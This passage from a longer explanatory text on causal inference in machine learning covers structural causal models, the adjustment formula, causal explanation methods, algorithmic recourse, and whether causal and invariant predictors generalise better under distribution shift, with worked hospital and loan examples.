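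The Shapley value of asthma for an asthmatic would be 5.6 − 7.55 = −1.95 percentage points. This describes the model correctly, but a doctor could not learn from it that the low risk depends on intensive care. Deleting asthma from the model would not solve the problem, because the model would then predict 7.55 per cent for everyone, far below the 20 per cent risk of an asthmatic on the ward.

### Structural equations, interventions and counterfactuals

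The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a widely used notation for such problems. It starts from a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. Each structural equation calculates a variable from its direct causes and a term U that stands for everything else that affects it. For the hospital, the equations are

asthma = U₁,

care = f(asthma, U₂),

death = g(asthma, care, U₃).

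The causal graph shows the same model without the details of f and g. It has arrows from asthma to care, from asthma to death and from care to death.

Unlike an ordinary equation, a structural equation works in only one direction. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, give the example of a flagpole. Its height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, even though anyone who knows the position of the sun can calculate either from the other.

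A confounder is a variable that affects both a supposed cause and its outcome. Asthma is a confounder here because it makes patients more likely to receive intensive care and also affects their risk of dying. Comparing deaths on the ward with deaths in intensive care therefore mixes the effect of the care with the effect of asthma.

To represent the intervention do(care = ward), an analyst replaces the equation for care with the fixed value "ward", deletes the arrow from asthma to care, and leaves the other equations unchanged. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) compares this to a randomised controlled trial. A trial assigns care at random, so asthma no longer influences which care a patient gets.

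A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that questions about interventions usually look forward, while counterfactual questions look back. Pearl arranges the kinds of question in three levels:

| Level | Question about the hospital | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many of the patients on the ward die? | P(death \| ward) |
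| Doing | How many would die if the hospital put everyone on the ward? | P(death \| do(ward)) |
| Imagining | Would this patient, who survived intensive care, have died on the ward? | P(death on ward \| intensive care, survived) |

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses aspirin to illustrate the difference between doing and imagining. "Will my headache go away if I take aspirin?" is about doing, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about imagining.

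Pearl argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that a question at one level cannot be answered with information from a lower level alone. A shop cannot tell from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled a price, unless it recreates the market conditions from when the price was last that high. Most of the models described so far learn only from records of what happened, so their predictions answer questions about seeing.

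### The adjustment formula

An analyst can sometimes answer a question about doing from ordinary records by adding assumptions about causes. If asthma is the only confounder of care and death, then

P(death | do(ward)) = Σ P(death | ward, z) × P(z),

where z is "asthma" or "no asthma" and the sum runs over both. This is called the adjustment formula. It takes the death rate on the ward for each group and weights it by the group's share of all patients:

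0.20 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.15.

So 15 per cent of patients would die if the hospital put everyone on the ward. The observed death rate on the ward is only 11 per cent, because asthmatics make up just a tenth of the patients there:

0.20 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.11.

The same calculation for intensive care gives a death rate of 4.5 per cent, compared with an observed 4.1 per cent. Intensive care therefore lowers the death rate by 10.5 percentage points, whereas a simple comparison of the wards gives a reduction of 6.9 points.

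The result is wrong if the hospital's doctors also considered something missing from the records. Suppose they put only mildly ill asthmatics on the ward, and 30 per cent of the 900 asthmatics in intensive care would have died if they had been put on the ward instead. The death rate for asthmatics under do(ward) would then be 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 per cent instead of 20, and the rate for all patients would be 19.5 per cent instead of 15. The table of deaths would be the same in both cases. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) therefore describes the assumption of no unobserved confounders as untestable from observational data alone.

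The formula also needs data on each kind of patient in both intensive care and the ward. If the hospital had sent every asthmatic to intensive care, it would have no data on how often asthmatics die on the ward. A randomised trial could supply this data, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. Suppose the analyst also adjusts for how long patients stayed in hospital. Both the type of care and an early death affect the length of stay, so adjusting for it can create a misleading link between care and death. The same adjustment might still improve the model's predictions of who died.

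Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*, studied how well predictive accuracy helps identify models that estimate an effect correctly. They generated 28,800 datasets from known equations and fitted about 1.7 million regression models to them. Some models left out a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and others included a common effect of the two. Both mistakes bias the estimate. Scholz and Bürkner conclude that predictive accuracy is a safe guide only among models that are sufficiently consistent with the true causal structure. They used simple regression models and one basic causal graph, but fitting a more flexible model to the same data would not show which variables cause which either.

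### What a trial cannot tell one patient

Even a perfect trial may not answer a counterfactual question exactly. For example, an asthmatic who survived intensive care might ask whether she would have died on the ward. A trial could confirm that 4 per cent of asthmatics die in intensive care and 20 per cent on the ward, and still not answer her question exactly.

If intensive care never kills anyone who would have survived on the ward, it saves 16 of every 100 asthmatics. These 16 are among the 96 who survive intensive care, so the chance that it saved this patient is 16/96, or about 17 per cent. But intensive care might kill some people, for example through an infection from a breathing tube. If all four of the patients who die there would have survived on the ward, all 20 who would have died on the ward are among the 96 survivors, and the chance that intensive care saved her is 20/96, or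 about 21 per cent.

Both possibilities fit the trial because no patient can be in both places at once. To choose between them, an analyst needs the structural equation for death, which determines how the same patient would respond to each kind of care. The range is narrow here but can be much wider for other treatments.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

An explanation of a model can correctly describe how the entry "asthma" in a patient's record affects the model's output without describing how asthma affects her health, because these are separate causal relationships.

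In *MRxaI* (2023), Blake, Chockler and colleagues studied a network that detects tumours in brain MRI scans with a test accuracy of about 91 per cent. They used ReX, a program that searches for a part of an image sufficient to produce the network's answer. ReX covers different parts of the scan, runs the network on each altered copy and ranks the parts by importance. It then adds parts, starting with the highest-ranked, until the network gives the original answer from these parts alone.

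ReX usually selected an area that at least partly overlapped with the tumour, but sometimes it selected an eyeball. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post by a British research group, shows one such scan, which the network had correctly labelled cancerous. The eyeball was enough to cause that output, although it did not cause the patient's cancer. Blake and colleagues suggest that tumours and eyeballs both have sharp changes in brightness at their edges, which could confuse a network. Some developers remove the eyes and skull from scans before training to prevent this.

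The tumour might also have been enough for the network's prediction, so the result does not show that covering the eyeball would have made the network miss the tumour. The result also comes from partly covered scans, which look unlike any real scan.

Blake and colleagues ranked ReX above four other explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, because the areas it selected best matched a radiologist's outlines of the tumours. Oh and Jin's objection to such comparisons implies that this ranking identifies the method that most often points to the tumour, which may not be the one that best describes the network.

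The two kinds of cause are easy to confuse when the explanation sounds medically reasonable. In CHAI's example, a model warns of sepsis and the explanation lists low blood pressure as the main factor. A doctor might conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. This may be true, but the explanation only shows that the model used the blood pressure reading.

Causes in the model are much easier to investigate because an analyst can change one input, hold the others fixed and run the model again, which she cannot do with a patient. Sani and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tested a commercial program for detecting skin cancer on the same photographs with and without violet highlighting. How likely the program was to call a spot cancerous differed significantly between the two versions. Since nothing else in the photographs differed, the highlighting must have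 caused the change.

Researchers disagree about which explanation methods count as causal. CHAI says ReX is causal but SHAP and LIME are not. Janzing and colleagues interpret one version of SHAP as measuring the effect of setting a model's inputs. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. ReX looks for a part of the input that was enough to produce one particular output, while Janzing's version of SHAP averages an input's effect across values taken from other people. Both methods explain the model's behavior, so neither can show what causes a disease.

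### Drawing a causal graph of a black box

Changing inputs one at a time is less useful for a network that reads images. A biologist may want to know whether a bird classifier uses the shape of the wing or its pattern, but the inputs are pixels, and both features occupy the same ones. Sani and colleagues therefore propose a causal graph that contains the network's output and features that people have labelled, such as wing shape. They build it in three steps:

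1. Train the network on the images as usual and record its outputs.
2. Start with a graph that connects every pair of variables. Remove a connection if the two variables are statistically independent, either by themselves or among cases with the same values of some other variables.
3. Use the pattern of remaining connections to work out the direction of as many arrows as possible, on the condition that the output cannot cause anything in the image.

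The method, an existing algorithm called FCI, can also indicate that a feature and the output are related only because something unlabelled affects both. In many cases it cannot determine whether a feature causes the output or shares a hidden cause with it, so it marks the arrow as uncertain.

Sani and colleagues first tested this on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. They made the correct answer depend only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely. A trained network answered correctly for 81 per cent of new images. The researchers then left circles out of the list of labelled features. The resulting graph correctly showed vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output, and linked rectangles to the output only through something missing from the list. A method based only on correlations could have named rectangles as important.

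They also applied the method to a network that sorts birds into nine groups and classifies about 87 per cent of test photographs correctly. Across 50 resampled versions of the data, the method identified wing shape and wing pattern most consistently as possible causes of the network's output. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the most consistent possible causes were three findings that often accompany the disease, including fluid around the lungs. LIME and SHAP mostly highlighted the bird's body in the photographs and large areas of lung in the X-rays.

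The results for birds and X-rays seem plausible, but they cannot confirm that the graphs are right, because nobody knows which features these networks use. Sani and colleagues call their assessment subjective. The X-ray test also used only 239 images, and its graph could not include unlabelled features such as the scanner's settings.

Sani and colleagues describe the graph as an intentionally coarse approximation of how the network calculates its output from pixels. The graph does not turn the network into a causal model of birds or lungs. Like any post-hoc explanation, it can be unfaithful to the network. An arrow from "fluid" to the network's output means that the sign of fluid in the image affects the output, not that fluid causes pneumonia.

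Khademi and Honavar take a related approach but use the model's own inputs. They treat each input in turn as if it were a medical treatment and estimate its effect on the output from many recorded inputs and outputs. If the records include every input, the assumption of no hidden confounders is safe, because nothing else can affect the output. If some inputs are missing, the method may attribute a missing input's effect to a recorded one. Outsiders who study a secret score such as COMPAS have this problem.

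### Recourse when one change leads to another

Borrowers who are refused a loan also need to know about real-world causes, because they have to act in the real world. A plain counterfactual explanation leaves out how changing one feature may change others.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

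An applicant has an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. Her score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, so she is $25,000 short. Either a $25,000 raise or another $5,000 in savings would be enough alone.

Now suppose that people in her position save 30 per cent of any increase in income. The structural equation is

savings = 0.3 × income + U,

where U is the part of her savings that doesn't depend on her income. Pearl's method for calculating a counterfactual has three steps:

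1. **Abduction.** Use the facts about her to find U. It is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. **Action.** Set her income to the new value, here $85,000.
3. **Prediction.** Calculate everything that follows from it. Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and her score becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

Each extra dollar of income adds 1 point to her score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points through her savings, for a total of 2.5 points. She is 25,000 points short, so a raise of 25,000/2.5 = 10,000 dollars is enough.

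Side effects can also make advice fail. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want to know where to plant rice for a better harvest. Advice based on a plain counterfactual might be to plant on higher ground, assuming that the temperature stays the same. But if the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the move may not improve the predicted harvest.

A causal model can also distinguish features that a person can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. An applicant cannot raise her credit score directly, but she may be able to raise it by saving more. Advice to "increase your credit score" therefore gives her no recourse unless it includes a way to do so.

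Karimi and colleagues tested their approach on German credit records, using equations they estimated by linear regression. One refused applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The plain method's advice was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which the equations predicted would also shorten the loan by two months. For 50 refused applicants, the plain method's advice required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal method's when the bank's model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree.

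Karimi and colleagues had already proved that, if the causal equations are right, the easiest intervention never takes more effort than successful advice from a plain counterfactual. The experiment therefore measures only how much less effort it takes, and it relies on the same estimated equations. Nobody followed the 50 applicants to see whether the advice worked. The measure of effort is also debatable, since it divides changes in age and loan size by their ranges and adds them up, and few people would compare a year of waiting with a smaller loan that way.

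Wrong equations can make causal advice worse than a plain counterfactual. Suppose the applicant who needs $225,000 has to support a parent and can save only 10 per cent of her raise. A $10,000 raise then adds 10,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 15,000 points to her score, and the bank refuses her again. A raise of $25,000 would have been enough even if she saved none of it. The savings might also take a year to build up, a delay the equation does not include.

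Karimi and colleagues say the main limit of their approach is that the true causal model is rarely known. They add that plain counterfactuals also rest on causal assumptions, because using them as advice assumes that the other features will stay the same. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), uses probabilities to handle uncertainty about the causal model. A bank could also calculate the required raise for several plausible savings rates and tell the applicant the range. She would need a raise of about $16,700 at a savings rate of 10 per cent and $10,000 at 30 per cent.

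This kind of recourse works with a black box because the causal equations describe the applicant, not the bank's model. The bank only has to run its model on the predicted features. The equations predict how her features, and therefore her score, would change, but not whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay.

### Why a causal model need not be simple

The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death is easy to read but misleading as a guide to treatment. A causal model, by contrast, can be correct but too complicated to follow. The hospital's causal graph has only three arrows, but the equation for death could be a deep network with a million weights. A doctor could then see from the graph that care affects death, but not how the network calculated a 20 per cent risk of death for a particular patient.

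The graph can also become too large. Sani and colleagues published only part of their bird graph because the full version, with 27 variables, was too big to display easily. Those variables form 351 pairs, and anyone defending the graph has to justify every missing connection as well as every arrow. Lindsey and colleagues met the same problem on a much larger scale in their study of a language model.

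Records alone often cannot show which way a causal arrow should point. If two variables are correlated, either direction may fit the data equally well, so people have to add knowledge from experiments or from their field. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* finds that deciding whether any causal model fits a given set of statements is computationally harder when the statements involve counterfactuals than when they involve only ordinary probabilities.

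Making a causal claim more credible often requires a bigger model. If a hospital suspects that severity of illness influences who gets intensive care, it has to add severity to the graph, and perhaps also age, other diseases and the number of free beds. A doctor who wants to know the effect of intensive care may need only a small part of the graph, because she can ignore variables that do not confound that effect. But someone has to understand how the rest of the graph is connected to that part to know whether it is enough.

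## Whether predictions built on causes hold up when conditions change

Defending every arrow in a causal graph takes a lot of work, but the graph may be useful for more than explanation. Models that learn from records often perform worse when new data differ from the data they were trained on (distribution shift), as the pneumonia model did on X-rays from Indiana. Many researchers hope that a model built on the causes of an outcome would keep working in a new hospital, region or year.

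### The argument from stable mechanisms

This hope rests on four claims:

1. The process by which an outcome's direct causes produce it stays the same when the surroundings change.
2. A model that uses all the direct causes, and nothing else, can learn that process.
3. Such a model therefore keeps making correct predictions in new surroundings.
4. It is also easier to explain, because it uses few features and each of them really affects the outcome.

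*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states that if someone intervenes on any variables except the outcome itself, the distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes does not change. Suppose smoking and asbestos are the only direct causes of a lung disease. Smokers with the same exposure to asbestos should then have the same risk in every town, regardless of the town's average income or its hospital's X-ray machines.

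The process changes if something acts on the outcome directly, such as a new vaccine or a new definition of the disease. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, add that social scientists see no reason to expect causal relationships to hold everywhere. For example, smaller classes may improve teaching in Tennessee but much less in California.

A model also cannot learn the process if the records leave out a direct cause. If they omit asbestos exposure, a model trained on data from a town where nobody works with asbestos will underestimate smokers' risk in a town with an asbestos factory. Indirect causes are unreliable substitutes. Low income might predict the disease because poorer people smoke more, but a tobacco tax could change that.

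Even a model that uses every direct cause of an outcome may be wrong about cases outside its training data, such as 90-year-olds if it was trained only on people under 70. Predictions can also be stable but nearly useless. If smoking accounts for little of the difference between sick and healthy people, a model that uses only smoking will make equally poor predictions everywhere.

### Finding causes by comparing two hospitals

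Peters and colleagues also use the argument in reverse. If the full set of direct causes gives stable predictions, then a set of features whose predictions are unstable cannot be that full set. Their method, invariant causal prediction, searches for causes in records from several environments, such as different hospitals:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. Discard the set if the difference is too large to be due to chance.
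3. Keep only the features that appear in all the remaining sets.

Suppose two hospitals each have records of 1,000 patients. At both, 20 per cent of smokers and 5 per cent of non-smokers have a lung disease, but hospital A has 600 smokers and hospital B has 200. The records also show who had an X-ray with a portable machine, which has no effect on the disease. Hospital A uses the machine for 90 per cent of patients with the disease and 10 per cent of the others, while hospital B uses it for half of each group.

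| Features in the set | Patients | Have the disease at A | Have the disease at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 14% | 8% |
| Smoking | Smokers | 20% | 20% |
| Smoking | Non-smokers | 5% | 5% |
| Machine | Portable | 59% | 8% |
| Machine | Ordinary | 2% | 8% |
| Both | Smokers, portable | 69% | 20% |

Only smoking by itself has the same relation to the disease at both hospitals, so the method identifies smoking as a cause. A model trained at hospital A could predict very well there by using the portable machine as a shortcut, but at hospital B it would estimate the risk for patients X-rayed with the machine at 59 per cent instead of 8.

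If both hospitals used the machine as hospital A does, the set with both features would also pass the test. Step 3 would still remove the machine, because the set with smoking alone passes too.

This caution means the method can miss real causes. If the two hospitals had the same share of smokers, the disease would be equally common at both, and the empty set would pass. No feature would then appear in every set that passed, so the method would identify no causes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) report in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that in practice the result is often empty or includes only a few of the direct causes. This can happen because the environments are too similar or because a hidden confounder affects the outcome.

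If the method's test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5 per cent of the time, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every feature it selects is a direct cause. The analyst does not need to know what differs between the environments, but has to assume that none of the differences directly affects the outcome and, in the basic version, that there are no hidden confounders.

### Invariant risk minimisation

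With 30 features, the method has more than a billion sets of features to test. It also makes little sense for photographs, because individual pixels do not cause an animal to be a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore adapts the idea to neural networks. In its hypothetical example, a network trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels in deserts fails to recognise a cow on a beach. If 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90 per cent in pictures from another, the link between cows and grass varies, so the network should learn to ignore it.

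Models trained in the ordinary way often rely on such unstable links. In another of their examples, an outcome equals its cause plus random noise with variance v, and a third variable, such as a symptom, equals the outcome plus noise with variance 1. A regression that predicts the outcome from both gives the cause a weight of 1/(v + 1) and the symptom a weight of v/(v + 1). If v is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The regression relies mostly on the symptom, and its weights change between environments. A regression on the cause alone gives it a weight of 1 in both.

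Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a way to process the input so that the same final prediction rule is the best one in every environment. In its practical version, the computer minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the network's output and Rₑ is its average error in environment e. The slope shows whether multiplying the output by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If the slope is zero in every environment, a small adjustment of this kind would not reduce the error in any of them. A larger λ gives more weight to stability and less to accuracy.

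In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse simple data with stable and unstable features. They prove that, in the linear case, invariant risk minimization finds the best model that uses only stable features only if there are more environments than unstable features. A lender that treated ten regions as environments could therefore guard against at most nine unstable features. With too few environments, a model that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the best stable one.

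For non-linear networks, they prove that some model comes close to minimising the IRM formula and makes almost the same predictions as the best stable model on the training data, but still relies on unstable features in environments that are different enough. If the correlations there are reversed, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof shows that a good IRM score does not guarantee stability, though it does not show that training would produce this model. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of IRM can miss stable relationships even in very simple problems. It can also do worse than ordinary training in new environments, and it is extremely sensitive to which cases are in the sample.

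### Counterfactual diagnosis against 44 doctors

The best-known result in favour of causal models comes from diagnosis. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, argue that a doctor should look for the disease that is causing the patient's symptoms, which may not be the disease the patient is most likely to have. They give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. He may well have emphysema, because many smokers do, but angina better explains his symptoms.

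As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of such smokers have emphysema, which cannot cause nausea, and 10 per cent have angina, which causes nausea half the time. Other causes give 10 per cent of them nausea, and all these events are independent. If one of these smokers has nausea, the probability of angina rises to 38 per cent, but emphysema remains more likely at 60 per cent. An associative algorithm, which ranks diseases by probability, would therefore put emphysema first. A counterfactual algorithm calculates the probability that curing each disease would stop the nausea, which is zero for emphysema and 31 per cent for angina.

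Richens and colleagues ran an associative algorithm and a counterfactual one on the same causal network, in which risk factors lead to diseases and diseases lead to symptoms. Doctors and epidemiologists had set the network's probabilities. The test used 1,671 written cases, and each of 44 doctors diagnosed at least 50 of them. The doctors listed as many possible diseases as they wanted, 2.6 on average, and the algorithms gave lists of the same length for the same cases. The doctors' lists included the right disease 71.4 per cent of the time, the associative algorithm's 72.5 per cent and the counterfactual algorithm's 77.3 per cent. The counterfactual algorithm did at least as well as 33 of the 44 doctors.

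The causal algorithm ranked the correct disease higher than the associative algorithm did in 24.7 per cent of cases and lower in 1.9 per cent. For very rare diseases, it ranked the correct disease higher in 32.9 per cent of cases. Its first choice was correct only about 2.5 percentage points more often, so most of the improvement was further down the list.

Other doctors wrote the cases, so the results may not carry over to real patients. Richens, Lee and Johri also had a commercial interest. They disclosed in *Author Correction* (2021) that all three worked for the company Babylon Health, though the original article had declared no competing interests. Both algorithms used the same causal network, so the study shows the benefit of using that network to answer a causal question. The study did not compare the network with a black box or test it under changed conditions.

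### Sixteen tests in new settings

Nastl and Hardt did test models under changed conditions. They used 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data for each task came from different groups of people or places, called domains, and they trained models on some domains and tested them on others. They also consulted published research and a medical practitioner to make two lists of features for each task. The strict list contained only features that almost certainly affect the outcome and that the outcome is unlikely to affect. The broad list added features that plausibly affect the outcome.

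In all 16 tasks, the models that used every available feature were the most accurate in new domains, within the margin of error. They also lost significantly less accuracy than the strict causal models in seven tasks. The strict causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital. There they used 5 of 7,491 features and predicted the more common outcome for every patient, which made them stable and very easy to explain but no help to a doctor.

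Five tasks included features that the outcome probably causes, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task. In all five, adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and four related methods did no better than ordinary models using the broad list of features in any of the eight tasks with enough data to try them.

Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, so they repeated the tests with single features added or removed and with 500 random sets of features per task. Almost none of these sets did better than using all the features. The exceptions were all in a task about whether students would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved predictions in new domains. Since that skill almost certainly affects the answer, these exceptions don't favour causal models either.

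### How large a change has to be

The results are compatible because the two studies asked different questions. Richens and colleagues wanted to know which disease was causing a patient's symptoms, a question that directly involves causal knowledge. Nastl and Hardt wanted to predict an outcome, and an effect of that outcome can predict it as well as a cause can.

Nastl and Hardt also say that their findings do not contradict the theory. Under the theory, a model using all the direct causes has the smallest error after the worst possible change to the features. A model that uses all the available features can still do better after a mild change.

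Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with artificial data in which the outcome equals

a × (causal feature) + s × (weighted sum of non-causal features) + noise.

They trained models with s = 1. Models that used all features did better when s was still 1 in the test data, but models that used only the causal feature did better when s was −1. Suppose there is one non-causal feature, its weight and a are both 1, and the features and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error is then 1 + s² for the causal model and 1 + (1 − s)² for the model with both features, so the causal model does better when s is below 1/2.

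| Value of s in new data | Error with causal feature only | Error with both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 5 |

The causal model does better only if the non-causal feature loses more than half of its effect on the outcome. However, the formula uses the "non-causal" features to produce the outcome, so they would be causes too if it were read as a structural equation. The example therefore shows how the size of a change matters, but it does not model a real shortcut.

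Machlanski and colleagues also re-examined the three tasks in which causal models had fallen furthest behind. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in predicting income, had the least stable relation to the outcome, while many other features barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification was wrong or that important confounders were missing. This may explain the result, but a bank building a causal model could run into the same problems, since it would have to choose features from similarly incomplete data and research.

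Causal models may have a clearer advantage when conditions change more drastically. Nastl and Hardt suggest two such cases. One is predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where asthmatics would no longer get intensive care. The other is predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that a method based on causal assumptions had the highest worst-domain accuracy of all the methods tested, but was only competitive on average. A hospital that cares most about avoiding a disastrous failure might still prefer such a method.

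### Why the causes are hard to identify

A correlation between two variables does not show which one causes the other, and measuring a third variable may not show it either. Suppose job loss and credit scores are correlated, but not among people with the same number of missed payments. Job loss might lead to missed payments, which lower the score. A low score might instead lead to missed payments, which lead to job loss, or missed payments might cause both. All three explanations predict the same pattern of correlations.

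Kostin and colleagues note that when there are hidden confounders, even someone who knows the full graph and which variables have changed may be left with up to 2^(d/4) candidate sets of stable features, where d is the number of features. For 40 features, that is up to 1,024 sets.

Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that look for causes automatically. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in 1 of 6 tasks, FCI in 1 of 14, and PC, an older algorithm, in 4 of 14. These figures don't measure accuracy, because nobody knows all the true causes. Some answers were doubtful. For example, PC classified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but Nastl and Hardt see it as a result. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) notes that such an algorithm is difficult to check with the data at hand, so an analyst may not know whether to trust it.

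Experts can supply some of the missing knowledge, but causation often runs in both directions. For instance, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, and insulin treatment for diabetes can lead to weight gain, so Nastl and Hardt put obesity only on their broad list.

With images and text, researchers first have to turn pixels or words into variables that could be causes, such as the shape of a nodule. Causal representation learning is the attempt to learn these variables from data. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that finding causes is much harder when the relevant variables are hidden, and that methods such as invariant risk minimization (IRM) have few formal guarantees.

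Language models could suggest causal graphs using what they have learned from medical texts. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical language models reason, describes their causal abilities as debated. It reports that GPT-4 can infer the direction of cause and effect between some variables, which allowed accurate diagnosis of neuropathic pain. But a model may only be repeating a relationship from its training text, and getting individual arrows in a graph right does not show that it would detect a missing confounder.

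Incomplete causal knowledge can still be useful if a hospital has some data from the new setting. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone, which changes how one symptom appears. Doctors know the causes of the disease but are unsure whether a second symptom is stable. They could train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the second symptom, then compare them on a small number of patients from the new population.

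For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new patients needed to choose well is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two models' average squared errors. Halving Δ therefore about doubles the number of patients the hospital needs. The result assumes that the original data are plentiful and that the populations' features are not too different. Large changes tend to increase Δ, so a few patients may be enough when a wrong choice would do the most harm. When Δ is very small, no method can reliably pick the better model, but choosing the worse one makes little difference.
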